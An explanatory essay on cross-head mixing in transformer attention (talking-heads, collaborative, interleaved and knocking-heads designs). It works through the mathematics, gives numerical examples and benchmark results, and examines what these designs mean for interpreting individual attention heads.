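# Cross-Head Mixing in Transformer Attention and Whether Individual Heads Can Be Interpreted

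## What is an attention head, and what would make one interpretable?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Their attention layers move information from one token position to another, and each layer does this with several attention heads, which are parallel computations that each have their own learned matrices. In the standard design, the heads of a layer run independently until the layer adds up their outputs. Some designs add a mixing matrix, a small table of learned weights, and use it to replace each head's intermediate results with a weighted sum of the results from all the heads.

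The difference matters for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer what a trained network computes. Much of that work studies one head at a time. A researcher examines which tokens the head draws on and what it adds to the network's running state, then describes the head's function. To judge whether mixing undermines this method, we need to know why it works without mixing and what "interpretable" means for a head.

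### How one head computes its output

The network first turns each token into a vector. This vector has 768 entries in the base version of T5, the Google language model used for many of the experiments in *Talking-Heads Attention* (Shazeer, Lan and colleagues, 2020). Every layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. The running vector at a token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

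Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. A head multiplies x_i by its query matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the vector x_j at each position j by its key matrix W_K and its value matrix W_V to get a key and a value. Queries, keys and values are short, with 64 entries each in T5 base. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of query and key, divided by a constant that depends on the key length d_k:

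s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d_k

The softmax function then turns the scores for position i into attention weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

These weights are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. All the weights share a denominator, so raising the score of one token lowers the weight of every other token. The head uses the weights to average the values, and its output matrix O turns the average back into a vector of full length:

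head output at i = O Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j

In a model that generates text from left to right, j runs over position i and the positions before it. In a model such as BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, j runs over the whole sequence.

The four matrices enter this formula only as two products: the score depends on A = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the output depends on B = O W_V. Elhage and colleagues call A the QK circuit and B the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what the head writes to the residual stream from a token it attends to. We can study the two circuits separately. As a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues suggest running an attention-only model once, recording all the attention weights, and then running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the input tokens. Part of the output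 comes from each token's own vector, which travels along the residual stream without passing through any head. The heads contribute the rest through their OV circuits and the frozen weights.

### Why the output matrix does not entangle the heads

Textbook descriptions usually stack the averaged values of all H heads into one vector and multiply it by a single matrix W_O, instead of giving each head its own output matrix. In T5 base, twelve heads with 64 entries each make a vector of 768, and W_O is a 768-by-768 matrix. Any entry of W_O may be nonzero, so it appears to blend the heads together.

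It doesn't. Cut W_O by columns into H blocks, O_1 to O_H, and write r_1 to r_H for the averaged values of the heads at some position. Then

W_O [r_1; r_2; …; r_H] = O_1 r_1 + O_2 r_2 + … + O_H r_H

Each column of W_O multiplies exactly one entry of the stacked vector, and each entry comes from one head, so no number in W_O acts on two heads. The stacked form therefore computes the same function as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results. Elhage and colleagues give this derivation and add that engineers prefer the stacked form because one large matrix multiplication is more efficient.

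The layer therefore adds a sum to the residual stream, with one term per head. Two heads may write along the same directions, so the terms can overlap, and later layers receive only the total. But anyone with the weights can compute each term separately.

### Separable, identifiable, single-purpose

People who call a head an interpretable unit may have any of three properties in mind, and a head can have one without the others.

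A head is *separable* if one can isolate its contribution to the layer's output. The sum above makes every head of an ordinary transformer separable, exactly and for every input. Researchers rely on this when they set one head's term to zero and see what changes. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) identified heads whose weights link countries to their capitals, and zeroed them. In one model, accuracy on questions about capitals fell from 97 percent to zero, while zeroing random heads left it at 95 percent. The isolation is exact only within the layer. Later layers compute their own queries, keys and values from the altered residual stream, so a head's effect on the model's final answer is not a separate term in a sum.

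A head is *identifiable* if the function that the model computes determines which head is which, up to renumbering. If two quite different ways of dividing the computation into heads produced the same outputs on every input, a description of "head 7" would partly describe an arbitrary choice between them. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti et al., 2026) gives a more general, formal definition, in which a setting of the weights is identifiable when any other setting with the same input-output function differs from it only by symmetry transformations that one layer applies and the next cancels.

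A head's query and key weights are never unique, because multiplying its queries by an invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose leaves every score unchanged. At most, one can recover the head's QK circuit, A, and its OV circuit, B. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that this is nearly always possible for a single attention layer. The core of their proof is an independence theorem, which states that if the QK circuits A_1, …, A_H all differ and the heads' outputs sum to zero for every input of every length, then every OV circuit is zero.

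Identifiability follows from the theorem. If two layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a larger layer whose output is always zero. We can group this layer's heads by QK circuit and add up the OV circuits in each group, with a minus sign for heads from the subtracted layer. By the theorem, each group's total is zero. The QK circuits within each original layer all differ, so a group holds at most one head from each. A head alone in its group would need an OV circuit of zero, which the theorem's conditions exclude. So every head has exactly one partner in the other layer, with the same QK and OV circuits. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, extended the result to rotary position encoding, a now common method that rotates queries and keys according to their positions.

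The condition that QK circuits differ is necessary. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) contains the simplest counterexample, in which a head with QK circuit A and OV circuit B is split into two heads that both have QK circuit A, one with OV circuit αB and the other with (1 − α)B. The output is identical for any number α, so one cannot tell from the function whether there was one head or two. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, show that this is the only kind of exception in a single layer, at least when one observes a single number computed from the final token's output. Heads with the same QK circuit merge into one, which vanishes if their OV contributions cancel. An algorithm can recover all the merged heads from outputs alone, up to their order. By their formula, this takes about 28 million queries for twelve heads and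 vectors of 768 entries.

I would not lean on these theorems too heavily. This is partly because they assume exact arithmetic.

Kim and Kim also use a two-head construction to show that distinct QK circuits alone do not guarantee a general limit on how much a small error in the outputs can distort the recovered heads. There is even less theory for models with multiple layers. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proved identifiability for deep softmax attention, but only for models with one head per layer and no residual stream. Even in that setting, calculations in standard 64-bit arithmetic on a three-layer example with small weights detected only 40 of the 52 independent directions in which changing the weights changes the output.

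The theorems compare layers that agree on every possible input, whereas training only rewards good predictions on the data. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on sequences from several independent hidden processes. The task constrained only the heads' total contribution, leaving substantial freedom in how the computation was divided among them. A trained layer can therefore have identifiable heads even though the task did not require that particular division.

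A head is *single-purpose* if one short description covers what it does. No theorem can guarantee this, because it depends on how well human vocabulary fits the head's two matrices, and any test needs a somewhat arbitrary threshold. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation, such as country to capital, if its weights strongly promote the right target for at least 15 percent of the word pairs in their list. This is a reasonable standard for saying that the head implements the relation, but it isn't evidence that the head does nothing else.

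### A head with one job, and a head with several

The best-known example of a head with a clear function is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers with two attention layers. Suppose a text contains token P followed by Q, and later P appears again. At the second P, the head attends to Q and raises the probability that Q comes next. If P has not appeared before, the head attends to the first token of the text and has little effect.

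The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A head in the first layer attends mainly to the previous token and writes information about P into the residual stream at Q's position. The induction head, in the second layer, has a QK circuit that gives a high score when the current token matches this stored previous token. Its OV circuit then copies the token at the attended position, which is Q. Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, even though ordinary statistics about which words follow which are useless on such text.

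The induction head is separable, like any ordinary head, and one sentence describes its main behavior well. If no other head in its layer shares its QK circuit, it is also identifiable within that layer. But that description would be false without the previous-token head one layer down, so even in this favorable case, isolating a head's contribution does not mean one can explain the head by itself.

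The opposite case can occur even in a transformer with a single attention layer. Each head's term there feeds directly into the next-token scores, so the heads are as separable as they can be. Elhage and colleagues consider a head that helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit must make both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit must make "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit acts only on "keep", regardless of whether the current token is "in" or "at", so the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

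A label like "completes phrases with *keep*" might still cover that head. But the architecture allows the same two matrices to also make digits attend to an earlier currency sign and raise the probability of "million". The head's term would be just as easy to compute, although its shortest accurate description would now be a list of unrelated behaviors. Interpretability researchers call such a head polysemantic.

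### The inference from dense matrices to unreadable heads

Shazeer and colleagues describe ordinary heads as performing "separate computations, which are then summed at the end". They present talking-heads attention as breaking that separation, with one matrix that mixes the heads before the softmax and another that mixes them after it. They plotted these matrices for a trained 12-layer BERT with 12 heads. A diagonal matrix would have left each head with only its own signal, but the diagonal entries were not significantly larger than the rest, nor were the matrices mostly zeros. They concluded that the heads exchange a significant amount of data.

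Shazeer and colleagues aimed to build a better-performing model, and their paper makes no claim about interpretability. Readers may be tempted to conclude from it that, because the dense mixing matrices make heads exchange data, no head can be interpreted on its own.

The density of a mixing matrix is not enough to show that individual heads can't be interpreted, because W_O is normally dense too. W_O acts on all the heads at once, yet its output is still an exact sum of one contribution per head. The effect of a matrix depends on where it sits in the computation, especially relative to the softmax, and on which objects one counts as heads afterwards. The conclusion that mixing makes heads uninterpretable is also ambiguous, since mixing might destroy separability, identifiability or single-purpose heads, and evidence for one of these losses need not be evidence for another. If heads in ordinary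 transformers often have several functions already, finding such heads in a model with mixing would not show that the mixing caused them.

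## How does a mixing matrix let heads exchange information?

For each pair of tokens, an attention layer computes one score per head, so a layer with twelve heads produces twelve scores. A mixing matrix replaces each score with a weighted sum of all twelve. This combines what different heads computed about the same pair, but moves no information from one token to another. In the original design, the weights are the same for every pair of tokens and every text. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) likens the matrix to a one-by-one convolution, an image-processing operation that recombines the color channels of each pixel separately.

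### Talking-heads attention, step by step

Shazeer and colleagues call the mixing matrix before the softmax P_l and the one after it P_w. Take a query at some position, and let j be any position it may attend to. The layer then does the following:

1. Every query-key head a computes a score, J_a(j) = q_a · k_a(j). (The constant √d_k is missing because the query matrix can absorb it.)
2. P_l mixes the scores: L_b(j) = Σ_a J_a(j) P_l[a, b].
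3. Every softmax head b applies the softmax to its mixed scores across all positions, which gives its weights w_b(j).
4. P_w mixes the weights: u_c(j) = Σ_b w_b(j) P_w[b, c].
5. Every value head c adds up its own value vectors with the numbers u_c(j) as coefficients. The output matrices and the final sum work as usual.

If P_l and P_w are identity matrices, this is ordinary attention, in which each head computes its logits, weights and output independently of the others. Talking-heads attention mixes across heads before and after the softmax, so "head" can mean one of a layer's h_k query-key heads, h softmax heads or h_v value heads. These three numbers can differ because P_l is an h_k × h matrix and P_w is an h × h_v matrix. Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with 6 query-key heads, 24 softmax heads and 6 value heads in each attention layer.

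### Two heads and three tokens

Suppose a layer has two heads of each kind, and one query can attend to three tokens. Query-key head 1 matches the first token, with scores (2, 0, 0), and query-key head 2 matches the second, with scores (0, 2, 0). Let the mixing matrices be

P_l = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]  and  P_w = [[1, −0.5], [0.5, 1]]

The rows of P_w stand for softmax heads and its columns for value heads. The numbers then develop like this:

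| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed scores, softmax head 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Mixed scores, softmax head 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| Weights, softmax head 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1 |
| Weights, softmax head 2 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 1 |
| Coefficients, value head 1 | 0.788 | 0.577 | 0.135 | 1.5 |
| Coefficients, value head 2 | −0.088 | 0.543 | 0.045 | 0.5 |

Without P_l, head 1 would give tokens 2 and 3 the same weight, about 0.11 each, because its own query and key produce equal scores for them. With P_l, softmax head 1 gives token 2 almost three times the weight of token 3, entirely because P_l mixes in information from query-key head 2.

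The softmax exponentiates its inputs, so adding scores before it multiplies their exponentials. Before normalization, softmax head 1 gives token j the weight exp(J_1(j)) × exp(0.5 J_2(j)). One query-key head can therefore suppress a token that another scores highly by giving it a very negative score. P_w acts after the softmax, so it adds and subtracts the resulting attention weights.

Step 4 can also make coefficients negative. Value head 2 has a coefficient of −0.088 on token 1 (0.245 − 0.5 × 0.665), so it subtracts a little of token 1's value while adding the values of tokens 2 and 3. An ordinary head cannot do this. Its output matrix can flip the sign of the whole average, but not the sign of one token relative to another. The coefficients also no longer sum to one. Whatever the scores are, they add up to the sum of the corresponding column of P_w (1.5 and 0.5 here), because the weights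 of every softmax head sum to one. The coefficients of a value head are therefore not shares of attention, and a heat map that shows them that way would be misleading.

The Differential Transformer (2024) is built around pairs of softmax heads, subtracting a multiple of one head's attention weights from the other's to cancel noise they share. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models*, show that the Differential Transformer without its normalization step is a special case of mixing by P_w. Value head 2 in the example has this form, with a multiple of 0.5.

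### Did short keys justify the mixing?

P_l was meant to ease a trade-off in the standard design. Engineers usually hold the total length of the keys in a layer constant, so more heads mean shorter keys. In T5 base, 48 heads would leave only 16 entries for each key. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that the dot product of two very short vectors carries too little information to match a query with the right tokens. With P_l, each softmax head receives scores that depend on all the queries and keys in the layer.

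They tested this in 2020 by training T5 base models to fill in deleted stretches of web text. The table gives log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better, and the time per training step.

| Heads | Key length | Ordinary attention | Talking-heads | Ordinary, seconds per step | Talking-heads, seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 1.695 | 1.659 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 64 | 1.678 | 1.641 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
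| 24 | 32 | 1.669 | 1.624 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 48 | 16 | 1.682 | 1.603 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

With 12 heads, the two matrices add 2 × 12 × 12 = 288 parameters to an attention layer that already has about 2.4 million, and perplexity falls by 3.6 percent. Going from 24 to 48 heads makes ordinary attention worse and talking-heads attention better, as the short-key explanation predicts. Each figure comes from a single full-length run, but Shazeer and colleagues also did four shorter runs of each configuration. The standard deviations across those runs were below 0.01, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. They also tested BERT with up to 768 heads, at which point each key is a single number, and scores on two language-understanding tasks were still at least as high as with fewer heads.

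But this explains only part of the gain. With 24 heads, mixing only the scores lowers log-perplexity from 1.669 to 1.652, mixing only the weights lowers it to 1.636, and mixing both lowers it to 1.624. P_w alone therefore provides almost three quarters of the improvement, even though it doesn't lengthen the keys. Xiao and colleagues suggest that P_w helps in a parallel way, by widening the channel through which a head passes on values. They also note that the weights affect the layer's output more directly than the scores do.

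Varying the three numbers of heads separately also gives evidence against key length as the explanation. Starting from six heads of every kind, raising only the number of softmax heads to 24 improves log-perplexity from 1.659 to 1.641, even though keys keep their full length of 128. Raising the other two numbers to 24 and leaving six softmax heads gives 1.667, which is no improvement. The model seems to benefit from having more distinct attention patterns, and mixing can produce them without adding more queries and keys.

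Partial mixing worked less well on ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that reuses one layer's weights throughout the network. With 12 heads, ALBERT averaged 80.32 across several tasks with ordinary attention, 79.88 with only the attention scores mixed, 80.36 with only the attention weights mixed, and 80.78 with both mixed. Shazeer and colleagues concluded that both matrices are needed. That conclusion is too strong for T5, and the differences on ALBERT are small.

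Better prediction did not always mean better performance on tasks. With 12 heads, T5's accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was 86.20 percent with ordinary attention and 86.19 with talking-heads. With 24 heads, it rose from 86.41 to 87.42. An ordinary layer with 24 heads and full-length keys of 64 reached a loss of 1.625 at 0.22 seconds per step, matching talking-heads attention with 24 heads and keys of 32, but it had twice the parameters. On that hardware, mixing therefore reduced the memory needed for weights but not the time per step.

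Most current language models consist only of a decoder, the part of T5 that generates text. In the 2020 experiments, mixing only in the decoder's attention to its own earlier output did not help. Log-perplexity was 1.671, against 1.669 without any mixing. But this decoder produced short outputs and also received input from an encoder. Xiao and colleagues later added static mixing to a decoder-only model with 405 million parameters and a more modern design, and perplexity fell from 11.68 to 11.17. This is a drop of 0.045 in log-perplexity, as large as the one T5 showed with 24 heads.

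A recent comparison on very small models gave more mixed results. *Data-Adaptive Mahalanobis Metric Learning for Cross-Head Attention in Transformers* (2026) reports that talking-heads attention lowered the average loss on English–German translation from 5.77 to 5.24, but slightly worsened average image quality when the models generated pictures pixel by pixel. All the image models were poor, so I put little weight on the image result.

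### Mixing at other points in the layer

Instead of mixing right around the softmax, a designer can mix queries, keys or values before the scores are computed, or mix the heads' outputs at the end. If the mixing matrix can be multiplied into a neighboring weight matrix after training, the finished layer is an ordinary attention layer of the same size, and the mixing only affected training. P_l and P_w generally can't be absorbed this way, because that would take longer queries, keys and values than the layer has.

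Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, mix the ingredients of the scores. They began with an observation about the base version of BERT. Each head made broad use of its own 64 query-key dimensions, but the heads overlapped heavily: about a third of the 768 dimensions captured almost all of the variation in the layer's combined query-key product. So they gave all the heads one shared query matrix and one shared key matrix. Head i keeps only a vector m_i with one number per shared dimension r, and computes its score as

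s_i = Σ_r m_i[r] q[r] k[r]

Ordinary attention is the special case in which m_i contains ones for the head's own 64 dimensions and zeros elsewhere. Mixing by P_l is another special case, in which m_i is constant within each block of 64. This design, called collaborative attention, is therefore a finer-grained version of score mixing, but it has no counterpart to P_w.

They wanted to compress the model. They could make the query and key matrices four times smaller at the same accuracy and speed, and they could convert an already trained model by decomposing its QK circuits into shared parts. With 256 shared dimensions, a layer has a third fewer parameters but needs 70 percent more operations, because every head now takes a dot product over 256 entries instead of 64. On the graphics processor they used, one training step for such a layer took 5.40 milliseconds, compared with 5.27 for the ordinary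 layer.

*Interleaved Head Attention* (Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) mixes queries, keys and values across heads. For each head, the layer builds P pseudo-queries, each a learned weighted sum of the queries of all H heads, and it builds P pseudo-keys and P pseudo-values the same way. The layer then replaces every token with P consecutive virtual tokens, one per pseudo-head, and runs standard attention on the longer sequence. Another learned matrix combines the P results for each token. This adds 4H²P parameters per layer, or 32,000 with 20 heads and 20 pseudo-heads for each.

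Every pseudo-query can match every pseudo-key, so one head can form up to P² attention patterns. The scores also contain terms that talking-heads attention never computes. If a pseudo-query is q_1 + q_2 and a pseudo-key is k_1 + k_2, their dot product is

q_1·k_1 + q_2·k_2 + q_1·k_2 + q_2·k_1

P_l can reweight the first two terms, but the last two match one head's query with another head's key. Duvvuri and colleagues prove that their layer can compute everything an ordinary layer with the same number of heads can, and some functions that the ordinary layer cannot. In one artificial task, a layer must follow links through a graph and return the results for every chain length from zero to k − 1. They show that a single ordinary layer without a softmax needs at least k heads to do this, while theirs needs about √k.

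They also trained models with 2.4 billion parameters on 240 billion tokens, including models with interleaved heads, ordinary attention and talking-heads attention. They then trained the models further on worked reasoning problems, sampled 16 answers per question and took the most common one. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, interleaved heads scored 54.2 percent, ordinary attention 48.4 and talking-heads attention 49.4. On the harder MATH-500, the scores were 18.4, 15.6 and 18.2, in the same order. Talking-heads attention did best on short programming tasks, solving 43.1 percent within ten attempts, compared with 41.6 for interleaved heads and 41.2 for ordinary attention.

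The long-context results are harder to credit to the mixing. The virtual tokens greatly increase the computation attention needs, so the interleaved model compensates by restricting four out of every five layers to nearby tokens. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, this model averaged 44.0 percent and ordinary attention 35.0. But a model that also restricted most layers to nearby tokens, with no mixing, reached 40.6, so more than half of the gain may come from the restriction. The paper also reports inconsistent improvements over full attention for one part of this test, retrieval with several keys. The figure is 10 to 20 percent in the abstract, but 27, 32 and 112 percent for three text lengths in the results section. The GSM8K result is easier to credit to the mixing, because the restricted model without mixing scored only 46.9 there.

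Other recent designs do reduce to an ordinary attention layer. Peng and colleagues mix keys across heads, and separately mix values, before computing attention. A weighted sum of several heads' keys is still a linear function of the same residual stream vector, so a single ordinary key matrix could produce it. In a model with about one billion parameters, they found that this mixing alone behaved almost exactly like ordinary attention. The average over six benchmarks rose, from 45.88 to 46.39 percent, only when they also normalized the heads' outputs.

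Peng and colleagues present the version without normalization as a modified talking-heads attention, and argue that mixing values is as expressive as mixing weights with P_w. I think this argument is wrong. P_w connects the weights of one softmax head to the values and output matrices of all the value heads. Mixed values pass through the output matrix of a single head, which can pass on no more dimensions than one head's values have. An ordinary layer can absorb this kind of mixing, so their null result is expected and provides little evidence about P_l and P_w. The static mixing that Xiao and colleagues tested is much closer to the original design.

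*Knocking-Heads Attention* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies one extra transformation to the values of every head, with the same weights for all heads. Despite the method's name, the heads share learned weights but exchange no signals, so head 3's result still does not depend on anything head 5 computed about the text. The method raised the average score of a model with 6.1 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, from 49.13 to 50.39, and it made training more stable. Better performance after "head interaction" is therefore not in itself evidence that heads communicate.

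### Why mixing around the softmax is slow, and who uses it

In T5 with 12 heads, talking-heads attention needs about 5 percent more multiplications per attention layer, but a training step takes 20 percent longer. This is because, as Shazeer and colleagues pointed out, chips for neural networks are fastest at multiplying large matrices, and a 12-by-12 mixing matrix is tiny.

FlashAttention, a 2022 method that modern models rely on, has since created a bigger obstacle. It computes attention in small tiles within a chip's fast memory, processing each head separately and never storing the full table of scores. Talking-heads attention needs the scores of all heads for the same pair of tokens at once. Zhou and colleagues point out that the original talking-heads method requires the full tables, which makes it incompatible with FlashAttention. For 32 heads and a text of 8,192 tokens, these tables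 hold about 2.1 billion numbers per layer, or 4.3 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Xiao and colleagues measured the computational overhead of mixing in their own version, which computes the mixing from the input. They estimated that it would add only about 2 to 3 percent more arithmetic in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, but training ran at 83 percent of the speed of an ordinary transformer. With 33 billion parameters, it ran at 89 percent. These figures understate the slowdown from mixing, because half the layers in their model attended only to nearby tokens, while the ordinary model's layers attended to all tokens. They attribute the slowdown mainly to moving attention tables in and out of memory. They had not written specialized code for the chips, which they expected would recover some of the speed.

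This helps explain why newer designs move the mixing away from the softmax. Interleaved heads run standard attention on a longer sequence, so FlashAttention works unchanged. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Head Attention*, remove the mixing after training. During training, their layer derives extra query heads from a smaller set and mixes the heads' outputs with a matrix that starts as the identity. Both steps are linear, so the researchers then multiply them into the query and output matrices. The finished model has standard grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. The output mixing is redundant in principle, but adding it raised average accuracy by 1.19 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They think the mixing makes training easier and acts as a constraint against overfitting.

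The largest trial in that paper, from Baidu, used a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion active for each token. The paper's design beat grouped-query attention by an average of 2.6 points across twelve benchmarks. That gain reflects the whole design, including the derived query heads, not just the mixing.

There is little evidence so far that widely used models mix heads. The papers from Baidu, Meta and others describe research models, and none reports a deployed system that does. Ding and colleagues name LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Qwen2 as adopters of grouped-query attention, which has no mixing matrix. Peng and colleagues retrofitted a public model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to store two sets of keys and values per layer instead of four and rebuild the four with a learned matrix. This halved the memory for stored keys and values, but it required a long additional training stage and lowered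 the average score from 54.4 to 52.4. It is hard to tell whether closed models use mixing, because their developers rarely publish the design of their attention layers. Even published weights may not show whether a model was trained with mixing, because a developer can fold the mixing matrix into the other weights after training, as Ding and colleagues do, and release a model with only ordinary heads.

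## What do trained mixing matrices look like?

With 12 heads, P_l and P_w each hold 144 numbers, few enough to plot every weight through which a layer's heads exchange information. Shazeer and colleagues plotted them for the 12-layer BERT mentioned earlier. Their plots are the main published evidence that trained heads mix heavily, and plots from other models are scarce.

### The talking-heads plots

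Shazeer and colleagues plotted P_l, P_w and their product P_l × P_w. They scaled the entries of each matrix to lie between −1 and 1, so entries can be compared within a matrix but not between matrices. None of the three matrices is sparse or has a prominent diagonal.

They had expected the missing diagonal, because in talking-heads attention a query and key do not belong to any particular value vector. Query-key head 3, softmax head 3 and value head 3 share only a number. This explanation is right, but it also makes the missing diagonal weak evidence of exchange between heads, since a matrix that only renumbered the heads would lack a diagonal too. The evidence for heavy exchange is the density of the matrices, because a renumbering matrix would have only 12 nonzero entries.

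### Are the matrices well conditioned?

Shazeer and colleagues also report that every matrix is well conditioned, with a determinant above 10⁻⁹ in magnitude and a smallest eigenvalue above 10⁻³. They take this to mean that no significant approximation is possible. If that were true, someone interpreting the layer could not simplify it by, for example, replacing P_l with a matrix of rank four, which would leave only four independent combinations of scores to explain instead of twelve.

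A well-conditioned matrix stretches vectors by similar amounts in every direction. The usual measure of conditioning is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. Singular values are the stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions. Neither of the reported figures determines this ratio.

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and twelve eigenvalues of about 0.18 multiply to 10⁻⁹. A determinant this small is therefore compatible with perfect conditioning, as in 0.18 times the identity matrix, but also with poor conditioning. For example, a symmetric matrix with six eigenvalues of 1 and six of 0.04 has a determinant of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ and a smallest eigenvalue of 0.04, so it passes both tests. Yet setting the six small eigenvalues to zero gives a rank-six matrix that keeps 99.8 percent of the sum of the squared entries. The determinant also depends on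 the overall scale. Halving every entry of a 12-by-12 matrix divides the determinant by 4,096 and leaves the conditioning unchanged.

A smallest eigenvalue of 10⁻³ is hard to interpret without the largest. The ratio between them is 10 if the largest is 0.01, but 1,000 if it is 1. Even knowing both may not be enough, because mixing matrices are generally not symmetric, and the eigenvalues of a nonsymmetric matrix can differ greatly from its singular values. For example, the matrix [[1, 1000], [0, 1]] has a determinant of 1 and both its eigenvalues are 1, but its singular values are about 1,000 and 0.001.

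The BERT matrices may still be well conditioned. Their singular values would settle the matter, but the paper gives only the two thresholds.

### What the product leaves out

Shazeer and colleagues note when they introduce the plot that the softmax comes between P_l and P_w. The product P_l × P_w therefore doesn't fully describe how query-key heads connect to value heads.

The softmax can make a large difference. Take the two-head example from the previous section, in which query-key head 1 has scores (2, 0, 0) for three tokens and query-key head 2 has (0, 2, 0), and keep the same P_l. Now let P_w be the inverse of P_l:

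P_l = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]  and  P_w = [[1.33, −0.67], [−0.67, 1.33]]

The heads interact even though the product of these two matrices is the identity, which would plot as a diagonal. P_w would exactly undo the mixing of the scores if it acted on them directly, but it acts on their normalized exponentials. Without mixing, head 1 would give the three tokens weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. With these matrices, value head 1 has coefficients of 0.72, −0.12 and 0.06. Token 2's coefficient is negative because query-key head 2 scored it highly.

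There is one case in which the product is a good guide. If a query's scores for n tokens differ very little, the softmax is almost linear, and the weight of token j in softmax head b is approximately

w_b(j) ≈ (1 + L_b(j) − mean of L_b) / n

Substituting this into the P_w mixing step shows that each value head's coefficients vary from token to token according to P_l × P_w. So the product is accurate for heads that attend almost evenly to all tokens, but unreliable for heads that pick out particular tokens, which are the heads researchers usually want to explain.

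### Dense from training, or dense from the start?

A dense trained matrix may have been dense before training. Shazeer and colleagues do not state the starting values of P_l and P_w. They give starting values only for a variant that computes part of the mixing from the input. That variant trained well only if the weights generating the input-dependent part started small.

The starting values may have been similar to those in a later implementation, TensorFlow's *talking_heads_attention.py*, where both mixing matrices start from the same kind of random numbers as the layer's other weights. That code builds on *tf.keras.layers.MultiHeadAttention*, which by default uses a uniform distribution whose range depends on the size of the matrix, from −0.5 to 0.5 for a 12-by-12 matrix. This is only weak evidence because the BERT experiments used a different code base.

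If the BERT matrices did start this way, they would have looked much the same before training, because a random matrix of this kind is dense and its diagonal doesn't stand out. Its determinant is typically around 0.001, about a million times the reported threshold, so it would normally pass the conditioning test too.

The conclusion that the trained heads exchange data still holds, because a dense P_l mixes scores regardless of how it became dense. Talking-heads models also have lower perplexity, which shows that mixing helps them. But we can't tell from the plots whether training favored dense mixing. The queries, keys and values might have adapted to whatever random mixture they were given, in which case a much sparser matrix might have worked equally well.

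A more informative experiment would start each mixing matrix at the identity, so that the heads begin separate and any mixing between them has to be learned. At first glance, *Knocking-Heads Attention* (Zhou et al., 2025) seems to do this.

### Knocking-heads attention and its low diagonal

Write V_i = X W_i for the values of head i, where X holds the residual stream vectors and W_i is the head's value matrix. In the linear version of knocking-heads attention, every head then multiplies its values by the same matrix T^V:

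Ṽ_i = V_i T^V

Queries and keys can get shared matrices of their own, but these add little. In a test with 6.6 billion parameters, T^V alone lowered the loss from 1.856 to 1.839, and adding the other two lowered it only to 1.838. A second version replaces T^V with a small neural network, again with the same weights for every head:

Ṽ_i = 2 (V_i W_up ⊙ sigmoid(V_i W_gate)) W_down

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Zhou and colleagues initialize T^V, W_up and W_down as diagonal matrices that approximate the identity, and W_gate at zero. The sigmoid of zero is one half, which cancels the factor of 2, so both versions initially leave the values unchanged. With random initialization, the loss settled at a much higher level. Training does not necessarily erase the effects of a shared matrix's starting values, which is a reason to be cautious when interpreting the talking-heads plots.

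The neural network version gave the 1.26-point average gain in the trillion-token experiment described earlier. Reading comprehension improved by 4.32 points, programming by 3.90 and mathematics by 1.62, but general knowledge and reasoning barely changed (+0.23) and professional knowledge fell slightly (−0.42). Training loss spiked less often, and in the second half of training it stayed about 0.015 below the ordinary model's.

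Zhou and colleagues then plotted the learned matrices. T^V had low diagonal values in all the layers shown, which they read as "aggressive head-sharing". T^V started at the identity, so on this reading training moved it toward heavy exchange between heads. In the query and key matrices, they took high diagonal values to mean that a head's information stays in that head, and low ones to mean that heads interact.

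But the rows and columns of T^V do not stand for heads. They stand for the entries of a single head's value vector, of which there are 128 in these models. Written out, the equation for entry s of head i's new value is

Ṽ_i[s] = Σ_r V_i[r] T^V[r, s]

Every term on the right side of the equation comes from head i. An off-diagonal entry of T^V passes information from one feature to another within the same head's value. A matrix that mixed the four value heads of the trillion-token model would be 4 by 4. The neural network version also works within one head, since its only input is V_i.

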